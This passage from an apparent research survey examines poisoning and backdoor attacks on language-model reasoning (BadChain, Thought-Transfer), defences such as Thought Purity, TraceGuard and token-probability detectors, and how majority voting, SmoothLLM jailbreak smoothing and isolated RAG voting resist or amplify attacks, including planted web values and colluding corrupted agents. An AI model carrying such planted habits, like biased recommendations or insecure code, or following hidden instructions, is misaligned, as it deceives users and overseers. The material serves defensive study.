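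The researchers found only 17 cases in 680 where the model identified the false link and argued about it in its chain. Much more often, the model solved the wrong problem in its chain and then answered the original question as if it had not done so.

This is probably because every poisoned example had a diverted trace followed by a correct answer. Training on such examples teaches the model both to divert its reasoning and to ignore that reasoning when it answers. In an additional experiment that supports this explanation, the examples for the last link also had wrong answers, and 84% of the model's answers to that problem were wrong in the intended way. The figure stayed at 14% for the first two links, whose examples still had correct answers.

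Foerster and colleagues suggest that the special tokens separating the reasoning from the answer also contribute, by switching the model between two ways of continuing. When they added an artificial marker to the answers in the poisoned examples, the share of poisoned answers rose from 14% to 19.25%. This is consistent with their suggestion, but most answers were still not poisoned.

An attacker who keeps the training answers correct therefore gives up much control over the model's answers. The attack still harms anyone who reads the chain, because most chains about these problems no longer show how the model got its answer.

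Screening the data is difficult because honest reasoning also contains false starts. Foerster and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to flag examples whose question, reasoning and answer did not fit together. It flagged 43.9% of the clean examples, and in one of the poisoned sets it caught only 63.8%. Benchmarks would not reliably reveal the problem either. The most heavily poisoned model scored slightly higher than the clean version on two of three standard tests. On the third, it scored 33% compared with the clean version's 43%, a difference of three questions out of 30.

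Four of the same researchers later found that this kind of poisoning works much better for planting unwanted habits in a model. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari and colleagues again left questions and correct answers unchanged, but they added habits such as recommending a product, misstating a concept or writing insecure code to otherwise sound reasoning. They then tested the models on subjects that were not in the training data. For example, poisoned traces about organic chemistry led a model to give biased recommendations when a user asked about online privacy.

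The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, probably because a request for advice, like the earlier request for a list of great scientists, has no single correct answer to counteract the poisoning. The poisoned training data also raised scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 10% to 15%, presumably because most of the reasoning in it was good. A developer who chooses datasets by benchmark results would therefore have a reason to keep it. Filters that flag unusual text did not work, and language models used as reviewers caught the poison only if they also rejected many clean examples.

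### Training a model to resist

Thought Purity is an attempt to train models to recognise poisoned demonstrations and still give the right answer. Xue and colleagues made training examples containing triggers and malicious steps, with a warning tag at the start of the reasoning and a pair of tags around each malicious step. They then used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for a correct and properly formatted answer and one for using the tags correctly. They trained a separate version of each model for each benchmark. The table shows results under the BadChain attack before and after this training.

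| Benchmark | DeepSeek distilled: attack success | DeepSeek distilled: accuracy under attack | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Qwen3-8B: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.4% → 26.0% | 49.3% → 52.9% | 62.8% → 58.9% | 21.8% → 24.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 27.7% → 25.0% | 52.8% → 54.1% | 69.2% → 68.1% | 27.5% → 29.9% |
| StrategyQA | 38.5% → 34.9% | 53.7% → 54.9% | 90.2% → 88.2% | 34.1% → 39.4% |
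| Joining last letters | 47.3% → 51.3% | 13.3% → 14.0% | 78.0% → 76.0% | 2.0% → 4.0% |

The improvements are small, and in one case the attack became more successful. Qwen3 solved 86% of GSM8K problems without an attack, so the defence recovered very little of the accuracy the model had lost. Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, gained more. The attack's success rate against it on StrategyQA fell from 68% to 23%, although a second measure, the share of answers matching the attacker's aim, fell only from 58% to 46%.

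The reward for tagging seems to matter. When Xue and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the attack became more successful against Qwen3 on all four benchmarks. Even with both rewards, the models rarely gave what the researchers call a perfect answer, one that includes a warning and leaves out the malicious step. Rewarding the opposite behaviour made the DeepSeek model less accurate under attack on every benchmark, so someone who controls a model's training could also use the method to make the model easier to mislead.

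Truong and Le report a much larger effect from a different training method. They first fine-tuned models on about equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, with replies to the poisoned ones that point out the trigger and ignore it. This stage alone made GPT-OSS-20B raise false alarms on 13.4% of clean inputs and lowered its accuracy on clean inputs to 76.5%. They then trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies, with needless warnings among the worse ones. False alarms fell to 1% and accuracy recovered to 91.7%. The success rate of BadChain-style attacks dropped from over 80% to below 1%, and the defence also worked against backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning.

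Those figures may overstate how well the method detects unfamiliar attacks. Truong and Le describe their two test triggers as new to the models, but also list them as examples of the kinds of trigger in the training set. The malicious steps in training and testing were also of the same few types, though a model trained on arithmetic did detect most attacks on commonsense questions. The method looks for odd words or symbols, so it may not help when the trigger is an ordinary topic, as in the factorial experiment.

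Both methods require changing the model. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to check each step of a finished chain. This suits a developer who suspects that the main model is already compromised. The checker scored 93.5% on a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

Park and colleagues' detector needs no training. For each token rₜ in the chain, it compares the token's probability given the whole prompt x with its probability given only the earlier part of the chain:

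$$s_t = \log \Pr(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log \Pr(r_t \mid r_{<t})$$

A multiplication by 2.1 is very unlikely after a finished sum unless the prompt contains demonstrations of it, so s rises sharply at the malicious step. The detector subtracts a fixed allowance from each value of s, keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It separated attacks from normal replies almost perfectly on the two 8-billion-parameter models. It needs token probabilities that commercial providers often do not fully disclose, so the providers are best placed to use it.

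The detector ignores the first ten tokens, where its estimates are unstable, so Park and colleagues tested an attack that moves the malicious step to the start of the chain. This usually made the attack much less successful. They conclude that an attacker cannot have both stealth and success, but two of their results on StrategyQA contradict this. Against Llama 3.3, the modified attack succeeded 60% of the time, and the detector did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54. Against the larger Qwen3 model, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the detector caught only a quarter of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

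## Self-consistency: when a majority vote protects and when it entrenches the error

A developer who can't check every demonstration or document may use self-consistency to try to limit the harm from bad ones. Voting protects the user when an attack misleads only a minority of the chains. When the chains reach the attacker's answer more often than any other, voting makes the system more likely to return that answer than a single chain would be.

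### Voting amplifies the most common answer

Self-consistency returns ŷ, the most common final answer among the m chains, whether or not it is correct. Let p(a) be the probability that a single chain ends in answer a, and call the answer with the highest p(a) the modal answer. The chains run independently on the same prompt, so as m grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches p(a) and the modal answer almost always wins.

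Take a question with two possible answers and nine chains, so that a wrong answer needs five votes. If each chain has a 30% chance of giving the wrong answer, that answer wins about 10% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=5}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, 0.3^{\,j}\, 0.7^{\,9-j} \approx 0.099$$

If each chain has a 70% chance of giving it, the wrong answer wins about 90% of the time. The same calculation gives these figures:

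| Chance that one chain gives the wrong answer | Chance that it wins with 9 chains | Chance that it wins with 41 chains |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 45% | 38% | 26% |
| 55% | 62% | 74% |
| 70% | 90% | 99.6% |

An attack that raises a single chain's chance of a wrong answer from 45% to 55% raises the failure rate of a majority vote over 41 chains from 26% to 74%.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier" and prove how quickly the effect grows. Let c be the correct answer, w the most likely wrong answer and K the number of possible answers. Define

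$$B = -\log\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p(c)} - \sqrt{p(w)}\right)^2\right)$$

B is zero when c and w are equally likely, and it increases as their probabilities move apart. If the correct answer is modal, the chance that the vote gets it wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of chains:

$$\Pr(\hat{y} \neq c) \le (K-1)\,e^{-mB}$$

If w is modal, the chance that the vote gets it right shrinks in the same way:

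$$\Pr(\hat{y} = c) \le e^{-mB}$$

The bounds are loose for small votes. In the nine-chain example, they allow up to a 46% chance that the less likely answer wins, although the actual chance is 10%. But they also cover questions with many possible answers, where the result depends on whether the wrong chains agree with one another.

Suppose an attack leaves only 40% of chains correct. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the correct answer is still the most common, and by the bound a vote of 41 chains returns it at least 92% of the time. If all the wrong chains give the same answer, the vote returns the correct one only about 10% of the time. Voting therefore protects much better against an attack that scatters the model's answers than against one that steers it towards a particular wrong answer.

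An attack can also do damage without making its answer the most common one, because it can shrink the correct answer's lead, and a small lead takes many chains to detect. In *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) show that if the correct answer leads by Δ, then 2 log(1/δ)/Δ² chains are enough to return it with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% reliability, 38 chains are enough when the answers split 70 to 30, and the formula gives 600 when they split 55 to 45.

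Even without an attacker, the most common answer is often wrong. Li and Long sampled nine chains for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The vote chose a wrong answer on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each model, at least one chain found the correct answer but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems. In the remaining failures, no chain found it. The researchers limited each chain to 1,024 tokens, which may have inflated these figures by cutting off some longer solutions.

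### The same defence against two attacks

Studies seem to conflict on whether majority voting protects against attacks. Voting greatly weakened planted answers in some tests but made them more effective in others, and it usually strengthened BadChain, the attack that adds a malicious step to the demonstrations.

This table shows how voting changes the effect of Xu and colleagues' planted wrong answers with zero-shot prompting. Each cell gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, first with one chain and then with voting.

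| Dataset | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.5% → 6.9% | 11.7% → 8.8% |
| MathQA | 49.6% → 13.6% | 12.0% → 12.3% |
| MATH | 43.0% → 10.5% | 32.7% → 10.7% |
| HotpotQA | 56.4% → 49.1% | 28.8% → 48.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8% → 13.7% | 16.7% → 18.2% |
| StrategyQA | 49.3% → 16.0% | 14.0% → 17.8% |

Voting reduced ChatGPT's average from 46% to 18%, but GPT-4's average stayed at 19%. With voting, the two models had similar rates on most datasets.

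Voting can weaken one attack and strengthen another, even when both succeed equally often against a single chain. Suppose a planted answer misleads 30% of chains on every question. A single chain fails 30% of the time, while a vote of nine fails about 10% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Now suppose the planted answer misleads 60% of chains on half the questions and none on the others. A single chain still fails 30% of the time on average, but a large vote fails on almost half the questions, because the wrong answer is the most common one on the affected half.

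ChatGPT's results on MathQA resemble the case where the attack misleads a minority of chains on most questions, while GPT-4's results on HotpotQA resemble the case where it misleads a majority on many of them. The type of question may explain the difference. A chain that works through a calculation can reach the correct number despite the planted one, and chains that make their own mistakes often make different ones. HotpotQA asks for facts such as names, so a model that is unsure of the fact has little basis for rejecting the planted answer. Xu and colleagues did not report how the votes split on each question, so this explanation is untested.

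Some of the rise on HotpotQA may not be due to the planted answer. When GPT-4 answered before reasoning, with no attacker, voting also raised the share of overturned answers, from 24.0% to 34.6%. HotpotQA's answers are short text, and a vote can split when chains word the same answer differently.

The rates in the table also have different baselines, because each is calculated only on the questions that the same method got right without the attack. Accuracy under attack avoids this problem and leads to the same conclusion in all but one case. Voting raised ChatGPT's accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 71.1% on MathQA and lowered GPT-4's from 39.8% to 27.9% on HotpotQA. The exception is GPT-4 on CommonsenseQA, where voting raised accuracy under attack from 63.5% to 71.1% even though the share of overturned answers also rose slightly.

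Xiang and colleagues tested BadChain with a vote over ten chains. They report that replies contained the malicious step at least as often with voting as with a single chain in 41 of 48 combinations of model, benchmark and trigger. Against PaLM 2 on the letter-joining task, the symbol trigger worked 63% of the time with one chain and 77% with voting. Voting reduced the rate most for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, from 79% to 67%, and most of the other exceptions involved Llama 2.

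These results fit the mathematics of majority voting. With one chain, BadChain succeeded more than half the time in all but two of the 48 combinations, so the malicious result was usually the most common one. The two exceptions were both on letter-joining, where Llama 2 with one chain carried out the extra step 40% of the time with the symbol trigger and 36% with the phrase trigger. Voting reduced the 40% to 37% and left the 36% unchanged.

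Voting also gave the attacker more control over the final answer. With the symbol trigger, GPT-4 gave the exact answer the attacker wanted on 47% of MATH problems when using one chain and 69% when using voting. A chain must first solve the problem correctly to produce the attacker's number, and the majority outvotes chains with accidental arithmetic errors. Voting therefore helps the attacker in the same way it helps an honest user. Without an attack, it raised GPT-4's accuracy on these problems from 72% to 87%.

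All the chains in these experiments start from the same prompt and are independent only in their random sampling. A planted answer or a corrupted demonstration affects p(a), and therefore every chain, so sampling more chains can't remove that effect.

Voting shows the same limit when demonstrations contain accidental errors. Zhou, Tao and colleagues tested voting with GPT-3.5 on base-9 addition. With clean demonstrations, voting raised accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5%. With a few false steps in the demonstrations, it raised accuracy from 23.2% to 32.7%. With the most false steps, accuracy rose only from 6.0% to 7.5%.

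### Agreement and false confidence

Agreement between chains shows only that the model would probably give the same answer again, although developers often treat it as a sign that the answer is right. A corrupted prompt can therefore produce near-unanimous votes for a wrong answer.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested voting on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. One set of prompts included a clinician's explanation supporting the correct answer, plus a distracting or partly conflicting sentence. The researchers compared single answers from eight models with votes over 20 chains, or fewer for two models. They also recorded high-risk errors, meaning wrong choices that could plausibly lead to significant harm, delay or mismanagement.

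With the conflicting sentence, voting changed average accuracy from 94.5% to 94.6% and left high-risk errors at 2.8%. The models' confidence, which the researchers measured by how consistently the chains chose the same option, averaged 99.2%, so voting could change very few answers.

When the prompt contained the conflicting sentence, confidence across 34 models averaged 98.3% on correct answers and 88.3% on high-risk errors, a level that would not obviously alarm a user. The test was mild because most of the supplied evidence still pointed to the right answer. It shows that voting can fail to remove errors, but not how voting would handle a strong attack.

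Combining different models did not make the votes independent either. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models. On average, all three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when given no evidence and on 6.5% when given retrieved articles. The groups also did slightly worse on average than their best single member. Different models may share gaps in their training, and they can make the same mistake when they read the same documents.

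Chains can also agree on wrong answers when questions are hard. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 chains for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote over all 64 was less likely to be correct than a single chain on 56.6% of the questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 65.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

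These results are compatible because a few large gains can outweigh many losses. If a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly and its most common answer is wrong, voting removes most of that 20%. If its most common answer is correct and has a 40% chance, voting can add up to 60 points. Bahuguna's count includes even tiny losses, so the share of questions that voting harmed is a poor measure of how much it harmed them. The largest loss on any question was 47 points.

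High agreement did not make votes reliable in this study. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepted the winner of the first eight chains when at least three-quarters of them agreed and otherwise sampled all 64. The rule used less computation but gave almost the same accuracy as always sampling 64, so it did not catch the errors that most chains agreed on.

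The probability a model gave its final answer did not show which chain to trust. In a further test of Qwen, even when a chain disagreed with the winning answer, the model usually gave that chain's answer at least hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next option. This measure partly distinguished correct from incorrect chains across different questions, but not among chains for the same question, which is the comparison a vote would need.

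Wang, Wei and colleagues had found something similar in the original study of self-consistency. They weighted each PaLM chain by its length-adjusted probability under the model. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1% with weighting and 74.4% without it. The chains had nearly equal probabilities, so weighting changed little. A developer can't expect the model's probabilities to distinguish sound chains from corrupted ones in a vote.

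Small models often fail in the opposite way, with too little agreement among their sampled chains. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared greedy decoding with a vote over five sampled chains in models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Voting turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of mathematics problems, depending on the model, its numerical precision and the benchmark. Overall accuracy still rose in seven of the eight combinations, but fell by 3 points in the other.

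In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. The five answers included the correct one in 42% to 67% of the harmful cases. A win with so few votes is therefore a useful warning, since a few random changes could have produced a different winner. But Bahuguna's results show that a large majority doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Voting usually helps when the model is right more often than not and its errors vary. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu et al., 2025) tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions about safety and the law. Voting improved the average accuracy of 18 models but lowered that of the weakest, Vicuna-13B, by 0.6 points from about 30%. Accuracy hardly changed for models that already gave nearly the same answer every time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test involved no attacker, so the improvements measure ordinary reliability, not resistance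 to manipulation.

A developer needs questions with known answers to measure how often a vote is right. Li and Long used 659 such problems from GSM8K to choose the best of several vote sizes for GPT-4.1 mini, and certified an error rate of at most 10.9% with 95% confidence. The error rate on separate problems was 3.9%. Choosing the setting that happened to do best can make an ordinary error estimate too optimistic, and their method accounts for this.

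The guarantee holds only if the test questions come from the same source as the questions the system will face in use. An attacker who plants answers or triggers violates this condition. Accuracy on clean questions is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy under attack, and the developer also has to test prompts that contain the attack.

### Voting over altered copies of the prompt

A vote is more useful as a defence when the votes don't all come from the same corrupted text. Randomised smoothing makes several copies of the input, randomly alters each one and combines the model's outputs. The method is suited to defending against attacks that depend on exact wording, because a small change may break the attack while leaving a legitimate request understandable.

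*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, which applies majority voting to jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote on whether the jailbreak worked. The replies don't need to match word for word, because each one counts only as a successful or failed jailbreak.

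This can work because random changes to the prompt can make the safe result the most common one, which voting then amplifies. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 90% of attempts with an unaltered prompt. Voting over identical copies would make the jailbreak almost certain to succeed. If random changes reduce its success rate to 30% per copy, a majority vote of nine reduces it further, to about 10%.

SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends a string of characters found by automated search, to below 1%. It also outperformed the other defences tested against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language.

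Adaptive attacks are a more demanding test because an attacker who knows about a defence may find a way around it. The researchers could not apply GCG directly to the defended system, so they developed a modified version. With ten copies, this version was no stronger than attacks built for an undefended model. The result is encouraging, but the same researchers designed both the defence and the adaptive attack, and one failed attack doesn't show that all others would fail.

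*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the approach by disrupting each prompt and then repairing it. It gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and reports that its method works against established and adaptive jailbreaks. The method only requires sending prompts and reading replies, so developers can use it with commercial models.

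Changing characters probably offers less protection against a planted answer. A sentence stating that the answer is 12 keeps its meaning after a few spelling mistakes, and if the model can still read the user's question, it can usually read the planted sentence too. To remove the planted sentence, a program would have to delete or rewrite whole passages, which could also remove information the model needs.

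Tests on flawed demonstrations by Zhou, Tao and colleagues show how much the result depends on the task. The tests compared ordinary voting with one method that perturbs the prompt and another that masks parts of the prompt and asks the model to reconstruct them. The table gives GPT-3.5's average accuracy over three levels of false steps.

| Task | One chain | Ordinary voting | Perturbed prompts | Masked prompts |
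|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 13.1% | 18.5% | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| Turning instructions into symbols | 26.0% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Working out family relationships | 32.8% | 42.5% | 48.7% | 56.3% |

Masking was the most effective method for family relationships, but it badly hurt performance on turning written instructions into exact sequences of symbols. In that task, the demonstrations are as long as the test question, and the exact form of each symbol matters. Even with clean demonstrations, perturbation lowered accuracy on base-9 addition from 46.4% to 37.4%, while ordinary voting raised it to 61.5%.

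### Voting over separate documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved documents, a program can give each voter different documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) calls this an isolate-then-aggregate strategy. The defence divides the documents into groups with no overlap, asks the model to answer from each group separately and then combines the answers. A corrupted document can affect only the answer from its own group.

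This isolation limits how far the attacker can change the vote. Suppose the correct answer would win if every document were clean. An attacker who corrupts one voter can move a vote from the correct answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Corrupting k voters reduces the lead by at most 2k, so the correct answer still wins if its clean lead is greater than 2k.

Take ten documents and ten voters, with a clean vote of 7 to 3 for the correct answer:

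| Corrupted voters | Worst possible vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | Correct answer wins |
| 1 | 6 to 4 | Correct answer wins |
| 2 | 5 to 5 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | Wrong answer wins |

With no corrupted documents, the correct answer leads by 4 votes, so the vote is safe against one corrupted document but not two. Corrupting a document that already supported a wrong answer gains the attacker nothing, so the table shows the worst case, in which every corrupted document would otherwise have supported the correct answer.

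The same reasoning works from the vote the program receives. If the result is 7 to 3 and at most one voter is corrupt, the clean vote was at least 6 to 4 for the same answer. So the corruption did not change the winner, although the winner may still be wrong. If the attacker only adds voters without replacing any, each one reduces the lead by one, and a 7 to 3 majority holds after three additions. But a search system that always supplies ten documents may replace a clean one with a planted one.

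The guarantee depends on a realistic limit for k, because an attacker who publishes many similar pages may fill several of the ten places. The guarantee also does not cover text that every voter receives, such as the user's question or shared demonstrations, since corrupting it affects all the votes. Isolation also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several documents, because a voter may receive one of the facts but not the others.

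*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) described isolate-then-aggregate as the best defence available at the time. It also disputed earlier reports that a single poisoned passage is enough to control a retrieval system's answer, arguing that well-built systems are considerably harder to manipulate.

Later defences don't always count votes. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) filters documents by checking them for contradictions. When the list of search results is long, it samples the documents first. An adaptive prompt injection got past the filter more often than an ordinary one but did less harm to an undefended system. This may be because an attack has to make weaker claims to avoid contradicting legitimate documents. When the malicious document ranked 25th in the search results, the sampling step was unlikely to select it, so the adaptive attack was only slightly more likely to get through than the ordinary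 one (12.6% compared with 12.3%).

*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines retrieved passages in a way that provably limits how far poisoned ones can shift the combined meaning. It also sets a minimum accuracy, since a system could avoid every attack by refusing every question. The defence mainly targets false information in documents rather than injected instructions.

Isolating voters from one another doesn't protect a majority vote when the attacker controls most of them. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) studies groups of AI agents in which some receive a private instruction to favour a particular wrong answer. If every honest agent is right and every corrupted agent follows its instruction, a majority vote fails once more than half the agents are corrupted. It can fail with fewer corrupted agents if honest agents make mistakes. The paper compares voting with a method in which agents take turns adding to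 a shared chain of thought, so that an honest agent can respond to an earlier mistake. But the agents are then no longer isolated, and each one also reads what the corrupted agents have written.

### Answers that are hard to compare

Counting votes is harder with free text because two replies may mean the same thing in different words. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggested that self-consistency could extend to free text, given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. A poor measure can let a small minority win during an attack.

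*SMSR* (2026) demonstrates this with agents whose memory persists between tasks and contains a false claim inserted by an attacker. The paper's defence runs the agent several times with parts of the memory removed and combines the replies. Suppose four clean runs each say in different words that they don't know an account's spending limit, while two corrupted runs both reply "$50,000". Counting exact text gives the false claim two votes and each clean reply one, so the attacker wins with a third of the runs.

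In one test with 15 cases, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the program compared exact text, but only 13.3% of the time when it gave each reply a verdict and counted the verdicts. Both figures come from the same runs, so only the counting method differed. However, the verdict method needs a judge that can tell a malicious claim from an honest one, and that judge could also make mistakes or be attacked.

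Grouping replies by meaning would avoid the need to identify malicious claims, but honest answers still split if the groups are too narrow. With groups that are too broad, the program may count a dangerous variation as agreement with a safe answer, such as a reply that recommends the same drug at a very different dose. For a decision with a few clear outcomes, a developer can avoid much of this difficulty by asking every voter to choose from a fixed list.

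### Seeing every sample

A vote protects only someone who receives the winning answer and nothing else. A user who can read all the samples, or send the same prompt repeatedly and read each reply, can pick out a rare harmful output that would never win. If an output has probability p in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in m samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

If an output has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, it has a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 40 samples and a 63% chance in 100. Sampling more chains makes this output less likely to win a vote but more likely to appear somewhere.

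Huang and colleagues draw the same contrast between voting and a method called best-of-n, which uses a separate score to choose the best of several samples. In voting, the correct answer must appear more often than any other, while in best-of-n it only has to appear once, provided that the score ranks it highest. An attacker looking for harmful instructions is in a similar position to best-of-n, because they can judge the samples themselves and don't need the samples to agree.

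The refusal rate for single replies therefore understates the risk from a persistent user. An application that uses self-consistency can reduce the risk by returning only the winning reply, but it also has to limit repeated requests. If the chains can use tools, the program should also hold back actions such as sending an email or deleting a file until the vote is over, because otherwise a chain that loses the vote may already have carried them out.

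## Least-to-most prompting: how one corrupted sub-answer affects the rest

Least-to-most prompting keeps each sub-answer in every later prompt, so a single false one can make everything after it wrong, even if the model makes no further mistakes. It has no vote like the one in self-consistency, where the other chains can outvote a bad one.

### What splitting achieved in 2022

The method's largest gain came on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands such as "run left and walk" into sequences of actions. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 on the commands with the longest action sequences. It got 99.7% right with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought.

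On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%. It rose more, from 39.1% to 45.2%, on problems needing at least five steps, but fell slightly on two-step problems. Finding the right sub-questions for a mathematics problem can be most of the work of solving it, whereas a command or a list of words is easy to split. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the sub-questions by hand, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed.

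### Where outside text gets in

That result also shows how much an attacker could influence the answer by changing the list of sub-questions. The model writes the list after reading the user's question and some examples of how to split questions, so text in either can lead it to add, remove or reword a sub-question. If the list omits one of a project's costs, the model can answer every remaining sub-question correctly and still get the total wrong. The basic method has no later step that checks the list.

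An attacker can also corrupt a sub-answer, for example through a misleading sentence in the question or a poisoned demonstration of solving.

In the 2022 experiments, the model worked only from its prompt. An application today may also consult a web page or a file to answer a sub-question, and whoever wrote that document can supply a false value. *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (2025) reports that corrupted reference texts cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 60% to 3%. A prompt that made the model reason defensively about its references kept accuracy at 50%. The experiment did not split questions into sub-questions, but it shows how unreliable a single look-up can become.

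### Following one false value

Suppose a school wants to take 120 pupils to a museum. A coach holds 40 pupils, a museum ticket costs £6, and the school has £2,000 to spend. The model has to look up the price of hiring a coach on a web page, where an attacker has changed it from £300 to £500.

| Sub-question | With the true price | With the false price |
|---|---|---|
| How many coaches does the school need? | 120 ÷ 40 = 3 | 120 ÷ 40 = 3 |
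| How much does one coach cost? | £300 | £500 |
| How much do all the coaches cost? | 3 × £300 = £900 | 3 × £500 = £1,500 |
| How much does the trip cost with tickets? | £900 + £720 = £1,620 | £1,500 + £720 = £2,220 |
| Can the school afford the trip? | Yes, with £380 left | No, it is £220 short |

Every calculation in the last column is correct, so a reviewer who only rechecked the sums would find nothing wrong. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from false steps, but those steps conflicted with the problem. Here the question does not include the price of a coach, so the model has nothing to compare the false price with.

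A false value does not always change the final decision. If the school had £2,500, it could afford the trip at either price, though the model would still output the wrong amount left over.

### How errors add up

Even without an attacker, long sequences of sub-answers are fragile. If a problem has k sub-answers, each with probability p of being right when the earlier ones are right, the chance that all of them are right is

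$$p^k$$

If five sub-answers are each 98% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. For ten, it is about 82%. The final answer can be correct slightly more often, because a model sometimes corrects an error and some errors don't affect the result.

Zhou and colleagues' results on joining the last letters of words fit this formula well. Each sub-question adds one word to the list, and most of the model's mistakes came from dropping or adding a letter when it joined the new word's last letter to the previous answer. If the model always gets the first two words right and adds each further word correctly 97% of the time, a figure chosen here to fit the data, it should get a list of n words right with probability 0.97ⁿ⁻².

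| Words in the list | Measured accuracy | Accuracy predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| 8 | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 76.4% | 78.4% |
| 12 | 74.0% | 73.7% |

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting also accumulated errors, but faster. Its accuracy fell from 84.2% on four words to 31.8% on twelve, equivalent to a success rate of about 89% for each added word. Splitting the problem made each step more reliable, but the steps still depended on one another.

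An attacker can make the whole chain unreliable by corrupting one step. If each of the five sub-answers has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 90%. If a false document lowers one sub-answer's chance to 10%, the chance that all five are right falls to about 9%.

Voting on each sub-answer would remove most random mistakes. If nine chains vote on each of five sub-answers, with two possible values for each, and each chain is right 98% of the time, all five sub-answers would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Voting would give little protection against a false price that all nine chains read on the same web page.

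### The one direct test

Xiang and colleagues tested BadChain, their attack that adds a malicious step to the demonstrations, against least-to-most prompting, using Llama 2, the GSM8K problems and the symbol trigger. The model carried out the malicious step 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% under standard chain-of-thought prompting, and gave the attacker's exact answer 26.0% of the time, compared with 32.8%. Its accuracy on questions without the trigger was also lower, at 38.0% compared with 45.8%.

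This result is weak evidence on whether splitting a problem protects it. Xiang and colleagues do not state how many problems they used for the least-to-most test. Their main Llama 2 experiments on GSM8K used 131. If this test used the same number, the difference in the main success rate would be only four or five problems, which could easily be chance. The test also covered only one older model and one dataset, so it cannot show how the method behaves in general.

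The test also did not measure how an early error spreads, because Xiang and colleagues put the malicious step in the answer to the last sub-question, which had no later sub-answers to corrupt. They expected the attack to work there because the last part of a split problem looks much like the end of an ordinary chain. Measuring error propagation would require corrupting the first, middle and last sub-answers in turn and comparing the effects. Their attack may still be the only published one on least-to-most prompting itself, although researchers have tested related methods.

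### Answering each part in a separate context

Least-to-most prompting uses several calls, but each one includes the facts of the problem and the earlier answers. In factored decomposition, by contrast, the model answers each sub-question in a separate context, and the program combines only the answers. A misleading sentence in the original question therefore can't directly affect a sub-answer unless the model copies that sentence into the sub-question.

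In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in a single context. They tested an assistant with the same base model as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

Their factored method starts with a list of sub-questions, some of which refer to the answers to others. The model answers those that stand alone, each in a new context, then updates the list by filling in the answers. It repeats this process until it has enough information. In a final call, the model receives the original question with all the sub-questions and sub-answers.

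To test for outside influence, the researchers added a sentence to the user's message suggesting a particular wrong answer. In a separate test, they had the model introduce a mistake into one step, regenerate the steps after it and answer again. In this table, accuracy with a suggestion is the normal accuracy minus the reported drop.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Factored decomposition |
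|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Drop caused by a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy with the suggested wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
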